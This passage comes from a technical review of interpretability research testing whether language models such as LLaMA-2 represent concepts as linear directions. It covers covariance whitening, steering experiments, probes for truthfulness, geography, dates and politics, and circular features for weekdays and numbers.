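Random eigenvectors would probably not do equally well everywhere. In thousands of dimensions, they have no particular relation to any concept direction, so every concept direction has similar components along the strongly and weakly rescaled axes. The cosine between two concepts should therefore stay within a few hundredths of its ordinary value. On Gemma-2B, where the ordinary cosines between unrelated concepts were often large, a random matrix would probably leave them large. The near-zero values there probably require the real eigenvectors, although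 these also produce near-zero values for meaningless groups of words. The same control would be useful for Marinov and colleagues' language study, which reports that the covariance adjustment reduces the overlap between language directions.

### High-variance and low-variance directions

Acharya and colleagues describe where a direction lies by dividing its squared length, or energy, among the eigenvectors. They go through the eigenvectors from largest variance to smallest and plot cumulative energy against cumulative variance. If the energy along each eigenvector is proportional to its variance, the plot is a diagonal line. The Gini score is positive if the curve lies above the diagonal, which means a disproportionate share of the energy is in high-variance eigenvectors, and negative if it lies below.

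The activation measurements came from feeding the models individual words from the concept lists and averaging the differences within each concept. The score was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282. Layer by layer, the average went from −0.009 at the input embeddings to −0.277 at the final layer, so the shift develops as the network processes the word.

Acharya and colleagues found the opposite tendency for differences between unembedding vectors in the four models they checked. They compared each model's concept directions with 1,000 differences between random tokens.

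| Model | Concept directions from word pairs | Random token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.103 | −0.124 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +0.056 | −0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.046 | −0.095 |

The averages are about +0.07 and −0.10, and the p-value is below 0.0001 in every model. The comparison is imperfect because each concept direction is an average over several pairs of ordinary words, while each random difference comes from a single pair of tokens that may be word fragments. Averages over random pairs of ordinary words would be a closer control.

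### Random directions don't score zero

The negative scores for activations are less striking than they look, because a random direction also has a negative score. For example, suppose the variances along two axes are 4 and 1. The direction (1, 1) has equal components along both axes, so the first axis has 50% of the direction's energy but 80% of the variance, and the curve falls below the diagonal.

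Acharya and colleagues report the scores of random directions for nine Qwen models. These scores range from −0.16 to −0.21 and average −0.18, while the concept directions average −0.31. On average, random directions therefore get more than half the score of concept directions. The t-test reported for the 17 models (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹) is of little use if it compares the scores with zero, as the very small p-value suggests.

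The comparison with random directions is more informative, but its result is weaker. In 13 of the 17 models, concept directions lean further towards low variance than random directions do. For Llama 3.2, the gap between concept and random directions is close to zero on one of the paper's two measures. Seventeen coin tosses would give 13 or more heads about once in 41 tries, and models from the same family aren't independent, so the count by itself is modest evidence. The Qwen models show the gap at every size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with no clear trend as size increases.

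The contrast between the two spaces remains after this correction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, random directions score −0.161. The activation directions score below that, at −0.356, and the word-pair directions score above it, at +0.046.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Acharya and colleagues also located concepts in the activations with sparse autoencoders and linear probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. For each concept, they selected the five learned directions that differed most between its two sides. These directions had a mean score of −0.193 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.240 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.276 in Gemma-2-9B. Linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. The probes failed on Gemma-2-9B, where 21 of 26 had exactly chance accuracy, and the paper omits the probe results for that model.

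These negative scores are close to what random directions would give, although the paper presents them as independent confirmation. For Qwen2.5-3B, the random score is −0.175 and the probes' score is −0.185. Llama-3.1-8B has no published random score, but its spectrum resembles that of Qwen2.5-7B. The top tenth of the eigenvectors holds 27.5% of the variance in the Llama model and 26.2% in the Qwen model. The random score for Qwen2.5-7B is −0.186, so the autoencoder's score of −0.193 for Llama-3.1-8B is probably close to chance too. Gemma's variance is more concentrated, which should make its random score even more negative. The evidence for a shift beyond chance therefore comes mainly from the simple averages of activation differences.

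### Steering and parts of speech

Acharya and colleagues suggest that language models encode grammar in high-variance directions and word meaning in low-variance ones. In a steering test, they separately added the parts of each concept vector that lie along the top and bottom tenths of the eigenvectors, at four layers in the second half of the network. They then measured the rise in perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts real text, on ten Wikipedia passages. They also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from the activations, using only the top or the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors.

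| Model | Perplexity rise, high / low variance | Part-of-speech accuracy, high / low variance | Accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +383% / +223% | 64.1% / 62.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4.6% / +2.9% | 62.8% / 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-7B | +5.6% / +5.1% | 62.4% / 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.8% / +1.8% | 55.4% / 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.4% / +1.5% | 55.7% / 57.6% | 55.5% |

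Steering along high-variance directions did significantly more damage in four of the five models; the difference was not significant in Mistral-7B. The table gives each model's result at one steering strength. Many of the other results are unusable because steering damaged the model too badly. Acharya and colleagues kept only the 13 of 30 combinations of model and strength in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, a limit they acknowledge choosing after seeing the results.

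The limit excludes striking results both for and against the original claim. In Qwen2.5-3B at strength 20, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 82% and the low-variance part raised it by about 197,000%, the only significant reversal. In Gemma-2-2B at strength 100, the high-variance part raised perplexity by about 401,000% and the low-variance part raised it by 153%, which strongly favours the original claim.

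The part-of-speech results are also mixed. The high-variance directions did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but worse in both Qwen 2.5 models. On Chinese text, the low-variance directions did better in both Qwen models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-variance directions did better on English, as expected, but the low-variance directions still beat random ones, so they also carry grammatical information.

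### Low variance doesn't mean low importance

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) also provides direct evidence against calling these directions quiet. Xu took the final-layer vector's component along the 5% of directions in which the vocabulary varies least and replaced it with its average over other documents, so that the model lost only what was specific to the text. The experiment covered ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

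These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did. But in every model, their average effect on the predicted probabilities was several times that of the random changes, as was their effect on the error in predicting the actual next word.

This is possible because a prediction usually depends on a few plausible words. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" 50% each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the split to 73% and 27%. The same change to two implausible words has almost no effect. The variance of the vocabulary counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs involve implausible ones. Xu found that the difference between the two most probable tokens along the lowest-variance directions is several times larger than expected by chance. Most of this effect is common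 to frequent tokens in general, but a smaller part is specific to the plausible words in a given context.

The effect varies a lot between texts. Only 47% to 68% of documents showed a larger total change in the prediction than random changes caused, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess error.

Xu's result is compatible with the steering test. Acharya and colleagues compared low-variance with high-variance directions in the inner layers, while Xu compared low-variance directions with random ones at the last layer. High-variance directions can do the most total damage while low-variance ones do more damage than their effect on the token scores would suggest.

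The test exposes a weakness of the causal inner product. Xu points out that the squared length of a context change under that inner product is proportional to the squared distance it moves the token scores. The fixed covariance matrix therefore gives too little weight to context changes in the directions where the activations tend to point. The context-dependent matrix that Park and colleagues later adopted avoids this problem by weighting each token by its probability.

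### What the contrast implies for the two kinds of alignment

The difference in Gini scores is evidence against raw alignment. If a concept had the same direction in both spaces, its energy would be distributed the same way in both, so its Gini score would be the same. Scores of −0.356 and +0.046 in one model are incompatible with most concepts having cosines near 1, but they allow partial overlap, such as the cosines of up to about 0.35 that Jiang and colleagues measured on LLaMA-2.

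Whitened alignment, however, predicts a shift of this kind. According to Park and colleagues, one gets the context direction by multiplying the word direction by the inverse covariance matrix, which divides each component by the variance along that eigenvector. With variances of 4 and 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

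The first axis has 50% of the energy in the word direction but 0.0625/1.0625, or about 6%, in the context direction. A word direction that leans towards high variance can thus become a context direction that leans towards low variance, even though the two coincide after whitening.

The predicted shift is also large enough to account for the measured scores. Suppose a word direction in Llama-3.1-8B has energy proportional to the variance, with 27.5% in the top tenth of the eigenvectors and 1.8% in the bottom tenth. If the variance is treated as constant within the top tenth, the middle 80% and the bottom tenth, the formula gives a context direction with about 2% of its energy in the top tenth and 37% in the bottom tenth. Assume also that the Gini score is the area between the curve and the diagonal, which fits the published scores of random directions. The context direction would then score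 about −0.25, close to the measured mean of −0.282, although a finer division would probably make the prediction more negative.

This link between the contrast and whitened alignment is an inference from the formula. Acharya and colleagues didn't measure whether the inverse covariance matrix maps each concept's word direction to that concept's activation direction. The formula would push almost any word direction towards low variance, so a shift of the right size doesn't show that the two directions represent the same concept.

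There is also a simpler explanation that doesn't involve concepts. To change the odds between words by the same amount, the context vector must move further in directions where word vectors vary little than in directions where they vary widely. Differences between contexts might therefore lean towards low-variance directions whatever the contexts are about. Comparing the concept directions with activation differences between unrelated words would test this, but random directions would not be an adequate substitute for those differences.

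### A contrast that depends on the coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why comparing the two kinds of direction requires care. An activation difference is a step from one context vector to another, while a difference between two word vectors acts on contexts as a linear probe. A change of coordinates transforms steps and probes differently. They prove that no nonzero map from probes to steps is compatible with every such change, so identifying a probe with a step requires choosing an inner product.

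Whitening gives every direction the same variance, which removes the contrast without changing any predictions. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that can change while the model's function stays the same is a property of one set of stored numbers, not of the function. Their argument doesn't weaken the evidence against raw alignment, which is a claim about the stored coordinates, but it does count against treating the contrast as a discovery about how models divide meaning from grammar.

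LLaMA-type models provide an example of this freedom. After normalising the final vector, they multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. In a model with separate input and output tables, doubling one of these factors and halving the corresponding column of the unembedding table changes no prediction, but it reduces the vocabulary's variance along that coordinate to a quarter. Xu removes this ambiguity by multiplying the learned factors into the unembedding table before computing the directions.

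### Isolated words, an uncentred matrix and no LLaMA-2

The activation directions come from isolated words, which are unusual contexts. Given only "queen", a model uses its last-layer vector to predict the next word, perhaps "of" or "bee". The theory of Park and colleagues concerns contexts such as "She is the monarch of England,", in which gender changes the odds of the next word. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" as one-word texts may not be the context direction for gender that the theory describes.

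Short inputs may also cause an artifact, because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to a few tokens regardless of their meaning, often the first one. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the vectors of such tokens have large components along the directions at the low end of the spectrum. If a model reads a word with no start marker before it, the word may become one of these tokens. The difference between two such words could then lie more along low-variance directions for reasons unrelated to the concept. Placing the same words inside sentences would show whether this affects the results.

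The main analysis also uses an uncentred covariance matrix, meaning Acharya and colleagues didn't subtract the average word vector first. The average then counts as a direction of high variance, even though it cancels out when one word vector is subtracted from another. This lowers the scores of differences between words and may partly explain why random token pairs score −0.10. They report that the main effect remains when they centre the matrix or weight tokens by frequency.

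The 17 models do not include LLaMA-2, where the contrast may be smaller. Nguyen and Leng's measurements on the chat versions suggest that LLaMA-2's vocabulary varies almost equally in most directions. If so, the two spaces can differ less in which parts of the spectrum they use.

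## Truthfulness, geography and politics: directions in LLaMA-2's middle layers

The word directions so far all come from pairs or lists of single words, but many concepts can't be expressed that way. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false, so word pairs can't supply a direction for truthfulness. Researchers study such concepts using the vectors a model computes as it reads text, mostly those from its intermediate layers. They have often used LLaMA-2 models for this work too.

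### Truthfulness from six questions

Nguyen and Leng estimated a truthfulness direction from six questions, each with a true and a false answer. For "How does a telescope work?", the true answer mentions lenses and mirrors, and the false one mentions wormholes. They put each answer into a prompt asking the model to consider how truthful the answer is, and recorded the activations. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's activation vector from the true answer's, which gives six difference vectors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_6$ in each layer.

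To combine them, Nguyen and Leng rescale each difference to length one and treat the results $u_i$ as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density is

$$f(u)=c(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u}$$

where $\mu$ is the concept direction and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. Maximum likelihood picks the $\mu$ that makes the observed vectors most probable. The log-likelihood of $k$ draws is $k\log c(\kappa)+\kappa\,\mu\cdot\sum_i u_i$. Only the second term depends on $\mu$, and it is largest when $\mu$ points along the sum of the $u_i$. The estimate is therefore the direction of that sum. It differs from the plain average only in giving long and short differences equal weight. For the differences (4, 0) and (0, 1), the average points along (4, 1) and the maximum-likelihood estimate along (1, 1).

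The causal inner product enters through the definition of length. In a second version of the method, Nguyen and Leng first multiply the differences by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$, as Park and colleagues do with context embeddings, and transform the result back at the end. The estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda\;\propto\;\sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt{\delta_i^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\delta_i}}$$

At the last layer, the expression under the root is the variance of the changes in token scores that $\delta_i$ would cause across the whole vocabulary. The covariance matrix therefore affects only the weight of each difference. The formula contains no word direction, so the method uses the causal inner product but does not test whitened alignment.

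Nguyen and Leng then used the direction to answer TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with tempting false answers. They compared it with a direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which the vectors vary most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the chat models. The first two score columns are published results for two methods that take an answer from the model's ordinary output.

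| Model | Output, standard | Output, heuristic | PCA direction | Maximum-likelihood direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

The gain over PCA is between 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points. The reported standard error of the new method is 0.0 because each of the 15 trials only shuffled the order of the answers within the same six examples, which can't change a sum of differences with known signs. Nguyen and Leng don't report the relevant error, which is how much the score would change with six other questions. They also used the same six examples to choose the layer. In two of the six pairs, the true answer is a full sentence and the false one is a fragment, such as "42.", so the direction may partly capture the form of an answer.

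On five other question-answering benchmarks, the maximum-likelihood direction beat PCA in all 13 comparisons that Nguyen and Leng report for the base models. The largest gain was on OpenBookQA with the 70B model, from 62.5% to 71.5%. However, 62.5% is the published PCA result. Their own rerun of PCA gave 66.4%, which reduces the gain to about five points. On CommonsenseQA with the 70B model, there was no gain over the rerun.

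The two directions therefore differ much less in accuracy from each other than from the model's standard output. The 7B model's standard output is right 31% of the time, and using a direction inside the same model to pick answers raises this to almost 60%. Some of this gap may come from the prompt, which asks about truthfulness explicitly.

### Latitude, longitude and dates

Truthfulness has only two values, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested continuous concepts in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran tens of thousands of names of places and people through the base LLaMA-2 models and saved the vector at each name's last token in every layer. They then trained linear probes on these vectors to predict where the place is or when the person died. The probes use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Gurnee and Tegmark scored them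 by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, on names the probes had not seen. For comparison, they also trained nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 neurons.

| Names | Number | 7B linear | 7B nonlinear | 70B linear | 70B nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
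| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

These scores come from 60% of the way through the network. Accuracy rises steadily over the first half of the layers and then levels off. Nonlinear probes score barely better than linear ones and often worse, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the information is linear. Asking the model for a place's coordinates makes little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowers the scores.

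A probe could produce a good map even if the model doesn't represent latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might represent only which country a city is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn each country's latitude from the training data, rather than from the model, and place every city at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. In the 7B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the probe had never seen the country. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. For historical figures,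 removing a century raised the error only from 0.129 to 0.133. Gurnee and Tegmark call the geographical result weak evidence for a real coordinate system, because directions for larger regions could also produce it.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same test on vectors from GloVe and two similar methods. These much simpler systems give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The probes predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. LLaMA-2 does considerably better, but most of its advantage comes from getting the country or century right. Within a country or century, all the methods order names poorly.

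Some of the remaining advantage comes from knowing which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz tested fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, and they matched LLaMA-2-7B on year of death for the 63% of people who had such a vector. On coordinates, they matched only Pythia-2.8B, a smaller and weaker model.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such simple word vectors contain dates and places. They assume that how often two years appear together in text, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them, and prove that the main components of the word vectors are then waves along the timeline. The slowest wave rises over most of the range, so it gives a rough date, and a linear probe can add faster waves to make the date more precise. Under their account, LLaMA-2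 still contains information about dates and places, but a linear probe can succeed without the model having a dedicated variable for time.

### Liberal and conservative perspectives

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a political axis in LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They asked the model for a statement by the president and each member of the 2019–2021 US Congress, 552 politicians in all. The target was each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

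A separate linear probe was trained on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, using half of the politicians to predict the scores of the other half. The best head, in layer 15, had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the true scores, and the average prediction of the best 32 heads reached 0.870. A nonlinear probe reached 0.855. With randomly shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15, roughly the highest value expected by chance among 1,024 heads.

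Shuffling shows that the probes detect a real signal, but that signal may be mainly party membership. Suppose the two parties are equally large and their scores don't overlap. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random has a rank correlation of 0.75. If its rank correlation within each party is $r$, the overall correlation is $0.75+0.25r$, so an overall correlation of 0.87 corresponds to $r\approx0.5$. The probes therefore seem to capture some differences within parties, but much less than an overall correlation of 0.87 would suggest. Reporting the correlation for each party separately would measure this directly.

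News outlets don't belong to parties, so they make a better test. Without retraining, the same probes predicted the political slant of 400 US outlets, as rated by Ad Fontes Media, with a correlation of 0.798. The correlation was only 0.531 for 411 political parties outside the US. It was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but negative in some countries, so the direction seems to reflect a mainly American idea of left and right.

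Kim and colleagues also steered the model by adding the probes' coefficients to the most predictive heads while it wrote about nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample of 21 texts. When the researchers steered 64 or more heads, steering strength correlated with slant at 0.607. The correlation was 0.540 when they steered heads in layers 1 to 21 and −0.022 when they steered heads in layers 22 to 32.

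### Last-layer theorems and middle-layer evidence

That last result fits a wider pattern that Lee and colleagues describe in their survey. The theorems about linear representations cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the most accurate probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. For sentiment, both peak there and decline in later layers. A study of six properties, including hallucination and refusal, found that layer 15 of 28 worked best. Lee and colleagues also note that the clearest cases of nonlinear representation come most often from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

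Lee and colleagues treat this as an open problem. One plausible reason is that the last-layer vector is used only to predict the next token. After the name "Cairo", that token may well be a comma, and predicting a comma doesn't require the city's latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark remark that training encourages a model to represent a name in a way that suits any possible continuation. Later positions in the text can draw on the name's middle-layer vectors, but not on its last-layer vector.

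The mismatch also means that none of these studies tells us whether middle-layer directions align with the unembedding vectors. To ask that question properly, one has to account for the layers in between. Let $h$ be a middle-layer vector and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in $h$ changes the final vector $\lambda$. Adding a small step $\delta$ to $h$ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by about

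$$(J\delta)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The vector to compare with the word direction is therefore $J\delta$, not $\delta$. Suppose the later layers swap two coordinates, so that $J$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). If the word direction is (0, 1), the step $\delta = (1, 0)$ has a cosine of zero with it but changes the log-odds as much as any step of that length can. Comparing $\delta$ directly with the word direction still has some meaning, because each layer adds its output to a running total and part of $h$ reaches the end unchanged, but it ignores everything the later layers do with $h$.

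Raw alignment in a middle layer would mean that $J\delta$ points along the word direction $\bar\gamma_W$, and whitened alignment that it points along $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. Testing either would take three things:

- The concept needs a word direction, which truthfulness doesn't have.
- $J$ changes with the context, so $J\delta$ would have to keep roughly the same direction across many texts.
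- Random steps need to go through the same $J$ as a control, because the later layers may push many different steps towards a few shared directions.

The political probes need one more step because each reads the output of a single attention head. That output has 128 coordinates, which the model converts to 4,096 before adding the result to the residual stream. The same reasoning applies to the whitened version of Nguyen and Leng's method. They use $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ in every layer, but in a middle layer the matrix that measures how a small step affects the token scores is $J^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)J$.

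### What a successful probe proves

An accurate probe is hard to interpret even without any claim about alignment. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that such a probe shows less about a model than researchers often assume, because random features can also allow linear read-out. Suppose a network turns a number $z$ into thousands of waves, $\cos(wz+b)$, with $w$ and $b$ chosen at random. No single wave is proportional to $z$, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate $z$ as closely as we like over a limited range. A linear probe would then recover $z$ from a network that has learned nothing.

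They contrast this case with what they call a linear world model, in which the factors of interest account for most of the variation in the vectors. They propose three tests to tell the two apart:

1. **Reverse predictivity.** Instead of predicting the factors from the vectors, predict the vectors from the factors, and measure how much of their variance this explains.
2. **Spectral concentration.** Check whether the directions in which the vectors vary most are linear functions of the factors.
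3. **Transfer.** Train the probe under one condition and test it under another.

In a simulation with two factors, random networks with about 100 features already had a forward $R^2$ close to 1, but their reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. Trained networks with 1,024 features had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, although the forward $R^2$ was 1.00 in both cases.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real image models. Their main data set has 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two drawing styles, and the twelve factors are the positions of people and animals. DINOv3 had a forward $R^2$ of 0.88, while the same network with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random network. Twelve factors can explain at most as much variance as the twelve strongest directions do. In one of the two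 styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of that ceiling and the random network reached 5%. When they trained the probe on one style and tested it on the other, its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. Training clearly adds structure, but these models are far from being linear world models. On two of three standard benchmarks, however, the trained model had a better forward score than the random one but a worse reverse score.

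Reverse predictivity is a demanding test that measures more than linearity. In a vector with 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the first of which is latitude, latitude has a perfect direction and a forward $R^2$ of 1. But it explains only one of the 100 coordinates, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0.01. A language model's vector for "Cairo" also has to encode the city's country, language, size and history. A low reverse score would therefore not be evidence against a latitude direction in the sense that the LLaMA-2 studies use. Kutluozen and colleagues themselves say that we should probably not expect pretrained models to be linear world models.

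They tested no language models but suggest Gurnee and Tegmark's probes as a next step. Random features seem a weaker explanation for those probes than for the image results. Even a random network receives a cartoon figure's position, because it is visible in the picture, whereas the letters of Cairo's name don't contain its latitude. A LLaMA-2 model with random weights could use only words and spellings that names share, so it should do badly on most unseen places. For geography, the more serious alternative is that the probe reads associations between words, which Barenholtz tested. For politics, the success on news outlets came from the kind of transfer test that Kutluozen and colleagues recommend.

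### Readable information and used information

A probe can also be accurate when the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A representation has formed if a linear function can read the feature from the model's vectors. The model uses it if later computation depends on it, which only an intervention can test.

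Nguyen and Leng tested only whether truthfulness can be read from LLaMA-2's activations. Kim and colleagues changed the political slant of the model's texts by adding the probe coefficients themselves to its activations, which is direct evidence that the model uses these directions in layers 1 to 21.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe direction, and found one in layer 19 of the 7B model whose activation correlates with release dates at 0.77. When they fixed that neuron's activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Switching off a similar neuron for places hurt predictions most in sentences such as one calling Etna among the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". These results show that the model uses some neurons related to the probe direction, but they don't show that it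 uses the whole direction.

Lee and colleagues also argue that the linear representation hypothesis is hard to refute as researchers usually state it. If it says only that some features are linear, a counterexample can always count as one of the others. They propose that every claim name a model $M$, a layer $l$, a feature $f$ and a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

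$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,h^{(l)}_M(x)+b,\;f(x)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $h^{(l)}_M(x)$ is the model's vector for input $x$ at that layer, $\ell_f$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The model uses the representation if a specified change to that vector produces the corresponding change in the output.

The success of a linear probe can depend on exactly which feature it is trained to detect. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. On the same model and games, probes were 99% accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

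For geography, the definition turns "LLaMA-2 represents space linearly" into the refutable claim that, at 60% depth, a linear function of LLaMA-2-7B's vectors predicts the coordinates of the places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list with an $R^2$ of at least, say, 0.85. The New York list would fall far short of this threshold. But the first condition requires only an accurate linear read-out, so a wide enough set of random features can meet it whenever the input contains the feature being read out. It also allows $W$ to read several directions at once and places no constraint on the unembedding vectors. A model could therefore satisfy the definition for a concept without having either raw or whitened alignment.

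## Weekdays, numbers and rare facts: where a single direction fails

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that models represent some features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all features this way. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one much more speculative. The directions for gender, language and plurals in LLaMA-2 support the weak claim, but no number of such cases can establish the strong one. A single counterexample would refute the strong claim without refuting the weak one.

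A counterexample has to be a feature that the model uses but that no single direction represents. Thing⇒part failed the word-pair test, but it doesn't qualify because nobody has shown that LLaMA-2 uses a single feature to relate objects to their parts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found better candidates in cyclic concepts such as the days of the week (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

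### Why no direction can order seven days

If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle, 51° apart, projecting them onto the direction that points to Monday gives Monday 1.00, Tuesday 0.62, Wednesday −0.22, Thursday −0.90, Friday −0.90, Saturday −0.22 and Sunday 0.62, so three pairs of days get the same value. Turning the direction by 13° towards Tuesday separates all seven, but their order from highest to lowest is then Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Any projection rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other, so at most five successive days can appear in calendar order.

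The step from one day to the next has a more general problem, which doesn't depend on a circle. If $w_1,\dots,w_7$ are the vectors for Monday to Sunday, the seven steps add up to zero:

$$(w_2-w_1)+(w_3-w_2)+\dots+(w_7-w_6)+(w_1-w_7)=0$$

The seven steps from each weekday to the next add up to zero because they return to the starting day. Linear encoding would require every step to be a positive multiple of the same vector, and such multiples can't add up to zero. The average step, the usual estimate of a concept direction, is also zero. In the leave-one-out test, the other six steps add up to minus the held-out step, so the cosine between their sum and the held-out step is always −1. These results hold in any model, so experiments are needed to find out whether models arrange the days in a cycle and whether they use that arrangement.

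### Finding the circle and intervening on it

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to cover a two-dimensional feature with many learned directions with high cosines between them, so the researchers grouped directions by cosine, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the main axes of variation. In GPT-2, they scored 1,000 groups by how poorly each splits into simpler parts that are independent or never active together. The groups for weekdays, twentieth-century years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

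To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

They then fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score exceeded the old answer's by 2.58 on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. When they instead used the plane the autoencoder had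 found, the difference was 2.01.

This is good evidence that two coordinates are enough to tell the model which day the question is about. But it doesn't show that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an obvious order, so a single direction for size might seem sufficient. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a direction in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but also several circles. They model the activation for a number $a$ as

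$$h_a\approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]^{\top}\quad\text{with } T=2,5,10,100$$

where the list includes a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods $T$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. A line and one circle together make a spiral, or helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The component with period 2 gives evenness and needs only one direction, because its cosine alternates between 1 and −1 while its sine is zero for every whole number.

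"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add by combining angles, as on a clock. For 27 + 15, the last digits sit at 252° and 180° on the circle with period 10. These add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, the position of the digit 2. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers' angles add up to about 151°, the position of 42. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer tokens.

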